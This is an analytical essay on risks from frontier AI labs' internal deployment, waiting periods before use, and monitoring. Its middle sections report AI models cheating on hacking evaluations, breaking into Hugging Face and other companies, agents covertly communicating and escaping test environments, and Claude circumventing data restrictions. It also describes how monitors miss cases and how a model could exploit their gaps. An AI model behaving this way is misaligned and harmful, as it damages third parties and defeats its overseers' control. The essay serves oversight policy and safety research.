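Some models never reach a release decision. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff heavily use Model 2 to write software and automate engineering, and that the company doesn't plan to sell it. If outside testers wait for a launch, they may never test the model that does the most to build its successors.

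In a survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company said the tests were completed before, and another said they were completed only afterwards. A third answered "partial", meaning that outsiders had finished testing for hacking, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and situational awareness (a model knowing its own circumstances) before broad internal use.

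The companies' requirements for internal use differed just as much. One had no formal risk management requirements, and another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI said that models at its Critical level, or forecast to reach it, would need extra safeguards during development, but that it had no models at that level. It has since given GPT-6 Astra that rating for cybersecurity, so this rule should now affect its internal work. The companies were describing their own practices, and a company could give a reassuring answer by defining "broad" internal deployment narrowly.

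Anthropic reviews a model before deploying it internally. According to Mowshowitz, the Risk Report describes this review as having a "much shorter duration" than the one before a public release. It consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and most or all of the evidence comes from older checkpoints. As an added precaution, Anthropic first deployed Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls.

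Mowshowitz welcomes the review but thinks the main review arguably belongs at this stage, because internal deployment may be the biggest danger. He accepts that testing the final version first would be a burden. This is a serious objection to the slow tests, since a six-week uplift trial would keep the model from staff for six weeks. But an automated behavioural audit takes only a few hours. A company could run one on the exact version its staff are about to use and have people read the worst transcripts the next day. This would find only some of the flaws, but it would be better than relying entirely on tests of older checkpoints.

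### Harm before any release decision

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were taking an internal test of hacking ability and looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, so even a perfect release process would not have stopped it.

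The problem had started in training. OpenAI found that complicated attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then reinforced them. Agents that were supposed to work separately also found ways to communicate with each other and to reach the internet.

One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first signs.

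In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. This is a reasonable way to test a model, but it requires stronger protection around the test. OpenAI used software to monitor models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. The company later estimated that the version of this software it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

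Anthropic has had this problem too. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests, also without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the companies' internal models often hadn't gone through much safety testing. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months.

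OpenAI has since required monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. This gives on-call staff something close to a right to delay.

### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's voluntary code of practice all cover internal use. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, companies have to plan how to manage the risks, carry out the plan, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. An Illinois law also requires regular summaries of these risks, but of the three state laws, only California's is in force so far.

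None of these rules requires a company to get an official's permission before its staff start using a model. The more detailed reports are due only when a model reaches the public. For example, SB 53 would require Anthropic to publish a transparency report if it launched Model 2, but not while the model stays inside the company.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose that whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, it write a risk report explaining why the deployment is safe. The report would help most if it were due before staff got access, because a quarterly summary could arrive after the model had already written training data for its successor.

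### Whether flaws can build up from model to model

The worry about starting the next model too early depends on four premises:

1. Each new model depends on the current one.
2. Some flaws in the current model take a long time to find.
3. The company starts building the next model before it finds them.
4. A flaw is harder to correct once later models have inherited it.

If all four are true, a company could release models faster than it removes their flaws. Suppose a model launches with a flaw that nobody finds for 150 days, and the company releases a successor every 69 days, the interval between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The first successor comes out on day 69 and the second on day 138. When the company discovers the flaw on day 150, customers are using both successors, and the third is 57 days from launch.

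If the company had used the model internally for six weeks before the first launch, the flaw would have had that much longer to spread. To keep it out of even the first successor, the company would have to find it, correct the training and repeat the tests within 69 days of the launch.

The first premise is clearly true of the work that goes into a new model. But a successor can depend on a model without inheriting its flaws. Engineers may filter out the bad training examples, and later training may remove a habit from earlier training. OpenAI traced the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident to how it trained the model, not to flawed work by an earlier one, so the incident isn't a clear example of inheritance.

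Part of Anthropic's safety case supports the idea that flaws persist. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic argues its newest models are unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment because it trained them much like earlier models, in which it never found such misalignment. If similar training makes good behaviour carry over, it should also carry over a flaw that Anthropic missed in the earlier models.

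There is good evidence for the second premise. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its bioweapon classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. It noticed only after OpenAI's incident that models in some of its hacking tests could reach the open internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four such tests, all built by the same outside partner.

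These were faults in safeguards and test environments, though, and faults in a model's behaviour may be easier or harder to find. These cases also became public because they went badly. A flaw found and fixed the same afternoon would rarely make the news, so we can't infer from these cases how long the typical flaw lasts.

Outside reviews take time too. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, 97 days after 15 July, the last date the Risk Report covered. By then Anthropic had launched both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The reviewers worked only from the report and call their review relatively lightweight. More access would have made the review more thorough, but it probably wouldn't have made it faster.

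The third premise is also well supported. METR had assessed an early version of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, 22 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Anthropic must have started work on Mythos 5.2 before then, so a flaw that took a month to find in Fable 5.1 would have been found too late to influence the start of that work. Anthropic later promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, but this would help only with flaws that staff find in that time.

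How hard a flaw is to correct depends on where it is:

- **In shared code:** an engineer can often fix the bug in an hour, but models that have already trained with it may need retraining.
- **In training examples:** the company has to find every example the flawed model wrote. This is easy if it recorded which model wrote what, and very hard if it didn't.
- **In grades:** engineers may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint or train the behaviour out, and then check that the model hasn't just learned to hide it.
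- **In research results:** somebody has to repeat the experiment and work out which decisions relied on it.

Some corrections clearly delay training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused higher-risk training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks while it built better monitoring. Most of those tasks have resumed, but some remain paused until people can review them. OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold.

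On the other hand, finding a flaw can make it easier to deal with in later models. Once testers know what to look for, they can write an automated test and run it on every later checkpoint. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for companies that keep poor records. Saving old checkpoints and labelling each training example with the model that wrote it would cost little compared with retraining a frontier model.

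Undiscovered flaws therefore have the time and opportunity to spread, but this argument doesn't establish how often they do. A company could measure this by giving a small model a harmless quirk, having it write and grade training data for a second model, and checking whether the second model picks it up. Repeating this for a third and fourth model would show whether the quirk fades or gets stronger.

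### Faults that internal use reveals

Companies have a good reason to let staff use a model early, because people doing real work try things that testers don't think of and give the model fewer signs of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several faults. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found little real-world impact, though some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

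Keeping a model from staff until its tests were complete would therefore delay some evidence of whether it is safe. Limited internal use, as with Model 2, is probably the best compromise. Staff could use the new model for ordinary programming while an older one continued to write training data and grade answers.

But internal use reveals a problem only if somebody notices it. According to Mowshowitz, older Claude models read a large share of Anthropic's internal traffic and flag suspicious behaviour. A second stage filters the flags, and researchers manually review about 50 cases a week. In tests, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded most of the real problems in two kinds of case.

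This monitoring may be good enough for a fault that occurs many times a week, because it needs to catch the fault only once. It is much less reassuring for a rare fault, or for a model that tries to avoid the monitors. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitoring.

### Whether people can still check the work

At Anthropic, people still decide what to build, and engineers direct and review the code Claude writes. But the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

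Suppose an engineer used to spend four days a week writing code and one day reviewing it. If a model now does all the writing and produces eight times as much code, the engineer can review for five days instead of one, but each line gets only about five-eighths of the attention it used to get. The engineer also knows the code less well, having written none of it.

Anthropic has a Claude model read every proposed change before it can go into the codebase. When the company tried this on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so this is an improvement, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them. If Claude both writes and reviews the code, it may overlook the same mistakes in both roles. Anthropic could reserve human attention for the code where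 a mistake would spread furthest, such as the software that grades answers in training.

### Whether safety research speeds up too

Models that speed up AI development can also speed up safety research. In one Anthropic project, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

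This is an impressive result on a problem that matters for oversight. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't work as well on the large models that Anthropic sells. Many safety problems don't have a score that an agent can keep improving, and it's often hard to say what the right answer would look like.

Even if models made safety research and capabilities research equally fast, the slowest safety tests would fall behind. If automation cut the release cycle from nine weeks to five, a six-week uplift trial would no longer fit.

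### How fast research is accelerating

Recursive self-improvement does not yet appear to have had a dramatic effect, which is the most direct reply to worries about it. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to accelerate research inside the company was "in line with current trends" and that the model was well below the company's human researchers and engineers. In July, Anthropic had concluded that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for them.

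A model could be exactly on trend and still leave testers much less time before they face a far more capable one, because the trend itself has become steeper. *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. At the new rate, it grows eightfold in a year, up from about 3.3 times at the old rate.

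Focusing on whether models can replace researchers can also distract from earlier effects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviewed Anthropic's February report, raised the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before models fully automate it. It recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answer options, which should help detect a gradual change that a survey might miss if it asked only whether a model could replace a colleague.

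Anthropic's chief executive reached a more worrying conclusion than the one in the system card. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but he now thought researchers could use the extra time well.

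The essay and the system card don't necessarily contradict each other, because the essay is about the whole industry, not just what a single model added. But "drastically faster" is a stronger claim than Anthropic's published measurements support, unless the pace changed a lot after the Risk Report's cutoff in mid-July. Amodei has data that outsiders don't, and publishing it would help settle the question.

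His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident doesn't establish whether the timing of this forecast is right, but it showed that a model can do harm outside the company while its developers are still testing it, and that staff can see the early signs without understanding them. If the next such model is much more capable, eight weeks will be far too long to spend working out what it is doing.

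## What waiting periods and slower development would achieve

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their own work in the second half of 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced three such steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also set a waiting period of at least 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research that aims to make future models more capable.

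Amodei also proposed a longer wait that would apply to every frontier company by law. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with its own attacks and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The pause wasn't entirely voluntary, because OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold.

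### What each measure stops

| Measure | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Public access to new frontier models | Internal use and training |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Safety research and other internal work |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, for 60 to 90 days at every frontier company | The same, plus capabilities research with older models |
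| annawang's proposal | All internal use except safety testing, for 10 to 90 days | Further training of the same model |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Other research that met its new security rules |

A pause on public release leaves the risks of internal use in place. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that thieves could also steal a model that nobody is using.

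*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that delaying only a model's public release can make things worse by widening the gap between a company's best model and everyone else's. Outside researchers, officials and the public then understand less about what is coming, and power ends up with fewer people. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the essay favors public release before companies use them for that research.

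Anthropic's November steps fit this criticism closely. Its researchers must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while the public must wait until the filters are better, which could take months. The release pause makes more sense as protection against misuse, and even the essay says such delays probably reduce that risk in the short term.

The 14-day wait also depends on a distinction that is hard to apply. A tool that runs experiments faster helps safety researchers and capabilities researchers equally, so someone at Anthropic has to decide whether the new model may write it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this problem by blocking all internal use except safety testing. The proposal works like this:

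1. The company saves a checkpoint and computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights.
2. It files the hash with an outside auditor, which starts the clock.
3. Until the wait ends, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
4. Staff can then use that checkpoint for other work, but not a later one that is still waiting.

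In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, for example to stop another model that was already causing damage.

Training continues during the ten-day wait, so a company that submitted a checkpoint every day would, after the first ten days, always have one that had just finished its wait. Its staff would simply be working with a model ten days older than the newest. If the rule stopped training during the wait, companies would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in training methods would accumulate and then take effect all at once.

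### How many flaws a wait would catch

How long a wait should be depends on how quickly testers find flaws, which nobody has measured well. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model has 100 serious flaws, testers find half of them within 60 days, and every undiscovered flaw has the same chance of turning up on any given day. The share they find by day *t* is then:

share found = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/60)

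| Wait | Flaws found before use | Flaws still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 11 | 89 |
| 14 days | 15 | 85 |
| 28 days (20 working days) | 28 | 72 |
| 60 days | 50 | 50 |
| 90 days | 65 | 35 |
| 9 months | 96 | 4 |

The last row is a suggestion from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten working days, the same number METR had with Mythos 5.1. According to miclchen, AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that substantially new systems often need at least 20 working days, which is also the figure in the EU's code.

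If testers continue at the same rate after staff start using the model, they will have found 65 flaws by day 90 however long the company waits. With a 14-day wait, though, they will find 50 of those 65 while staff are already using the model.

Real use may also reveal flaws faster. If it doubled the rate, testers would find about 85 flaws by day 90 after a 14-day wait, compared with 65 if the company spent all 90 days on testing alone. But about 70 of the 85 would have been in a released model for up to eleven weeks. That's a good trade for flaws that engineers can easily repair, such as a habit of reporting unfinished tasks as finished, but not for a model that puts backdoors in training software.

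Testers probably don't find flaws at a constant rate. They find the obvious ones first, so a short wait is more useful than the table shows, and the last weeks of a long wait are less useful. However, some flaws may only show up at the end of a slow test. A 14-day wait would miss any problem that appears only in the final week of a six-week uplift trial.

### How far the measures would delay dangerous AI

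Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
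| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities.

The median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week training delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later. The estimate assumes that the pretraining run stops while other research continues. This assumption probably explains most of why the effect is so small, because researchers can spend the six weeks improving current models and finding better training methods to use in the delayed run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how much later the capabilities arrive.

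The estimate covers only the delayed run. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment. The reassignment should slow capabilities research a bit more.

A waiting period applies to each new model, so the delays accumulate, but the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate and assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would reach some critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence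 by only 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently support Lifland's. If the model overestimates how useful the previous AI would be, all of these delays are too short.

Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his proposed wait would provide only a few months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power a company can spend on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress as AI improves itself) by a year, and think even that would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. *Comparing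 AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) would ideally combine a cap with a wait, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more lasting benefits.

### Why a small delay can still help testers

A delay can help testers understand today's models better, which an estimate of when dangerous AI arrives doesn't measure. Suppose the next pretraining run would have started 60 days after testers began work on the current model. With the invented numbers above, they would have found half of its flaws by then. A six-week delay gives them 102 days and raises the share to 69%. The company can then correct more of those flaws before the current model helps to build the next one, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days.

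The delay also provides time for work that doesn't require a new model. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. If 100 people spend six weeks on this, they do more than eleven person-years of work.

However, postponing pretraining doesn't give testers more time with the new model. If the launch also moves back six weeks, METR or UK AISI could still get the model only a few days before release. Testers would get more time only if Anthropic left a longer gap between the release candidate and the launch. None of its three steps guarantees this, though the pause on general release may have that effect while it lasts.

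### Rivals at home and in China

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial delay. In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

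A legally required waiting period would largely solve this problem within the United States, because it would bind every frontier company there. Executives have also become more open to the idea. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown the same day. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Public support commits these companies to very little, though, and would mean more if one of them adopted its own waiting period.

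China is a harder problem because a US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If a 60-to-90-day wait delayed US progress by two to five months without slowing Chinese progress, it could use up most of a six-month lead.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the more important American lead is in computing power, at about nine to one. Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The US could therefore give up some of its lead in models and still keep pace while spending the rest of its computing power on other things. This works only while export controls keep enough advanced chips out of China.

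A US slowdown would probably slow China as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker US models to learn from or steal. Parrack adds that rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

These replies are fairly convincing for a delay of a few months but much weaker for the delay Lifland thinks necessary. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, and therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

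### What customers would lose

Amodei expects AI to help cure major diseases, so he has reason to take the harm from delay seriously. That harm depends a lot on which activity stops. A waiting period before a model is used for research does not affect customers at first, because the company can sell the model in the meantime. A pause on release affects customers from the first day, including security staff who would have used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

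Slower research could leave more computing power for customers. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. People would get more use out of current models but wait longer for better ones.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine shifting computing power from customers to safety research. In the model, doing this mostly early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if development is less dangerous to begin with. The best rule tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. The starting risks are assumptions, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But the result suggests that a company could get much of the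 benefit of a slowdown by doing more safety research, provided researchers can make good use of the extra computing power.

### Antitrust law and the September lawsuit

Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements that limit competition. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. On 18 September, six days after the other executives backed his call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had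 said safety work need not wait for one.

A company faces less legal risk when it decides alone. Anthropic presented its November steps as voluntary and unilateral, and none of them depends on a competitor doing the same. A wait required by law would carry even less risk, since a company could comply without its competitors' agreement. The lawsuit matters more for private coordination, because lawyers may now advise executives not to discuss release dates with competitors, even when both companies are worried about the same danger.

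### Ways around a waiting period

The simplest way to avoid a waiting period is to treat a new checkpoint as one that has already completed it. For example, engineers could train a model for another month after its 14-day wait and call the result an update. Under Anthropic's promise, the company itself decides whether the update "advances the frontier".

Filing a hash of a model's weights with an auditor makes this harder, because any change to the weights produces a different hash. annawang's rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as one checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. People could still argue about what "substantially" means, particularly if models already score near the maximum on the usual tests.

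A hash shows that a particular file existed when the company filed it, but not that anyone tested that file or that staff are using it. Tang (2026) notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently can't confirm whether a company's published test results come from the system it released, or whether the transcripts are complete. To confirm that the company is using the filed model, an auditor would need to compute the hash from the running model on the company's own machines.

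Checking one copy of a model wouldn't reveal a second copy running elsewhere. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around almost any rule that delays or slows development by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody is monitoring. Auditors would therefore have to check what all of the company's computing power is used for, including machines that supposedly serve customers.

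A company can also comply with a 14-day wait by running its overnight tests on the first day and leaving the model alone for the other 13, learning nothing from the extra time. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a test plan before the wait begins and a record of the hours spent on each test. Amodei's proposals take a similar approach, because companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.

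OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement learning run has no fixed end date and lasts until smaller runs produce more evidence of alignment. This gives staff a reason to gather that evidence, since the run can't start without it. But OpenAI decides when the evidence is good enough, and an executive in a hurry may accept weak evidence. A minimum wait plus a list of required results would address both problems better than either would alone.

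### Closer scrutiny without a fixed delay

Amodei's other main proposal is to permanently embed independent evaluators, from organisations such as METR, inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

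Embedding testers with the developer could give them much more time without delaying a launch. While Opus 4.6 was still in training, an embedded team could have started designing the experiments that Apollo later had no time to develop. The team could also check original records and directly observe whether researchers were respecting the 14-day wait.

But embedded evaluators would have no power to stop a launch. Amodei would let the government block releases, training and internal use, but only through a defined process. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for years may also become less willing to criticise them. Rotating the teams and letting them publish without the company's approval would help, though new evaluators would need time to learn how everything works.

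Continuous testing is the other way to get more scrutiny without a fixed delay. OpenAI's version begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company is also investing in models that would constantly attack its research systems to find weak points. These checks don't have to finish before a launch, so a faster release schedule doesn't cut them short.

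They can also reveal harms that no test before release could. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) point out that emotional dependence on a chatbot develops over months, and that users and attackers keep changing how they use a model. They compare this with medicine, where regulators keep tracking a drug's long-term effects after approval, and aviation, where safety checks continue for as long as an aircraft is in service.

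But both industries still require approval first. A company needs to finish the slow tests before it relies on a model if a flaw could spoil months of training or help someone build a weapon. Continuous testing can only look for what those tests missed.
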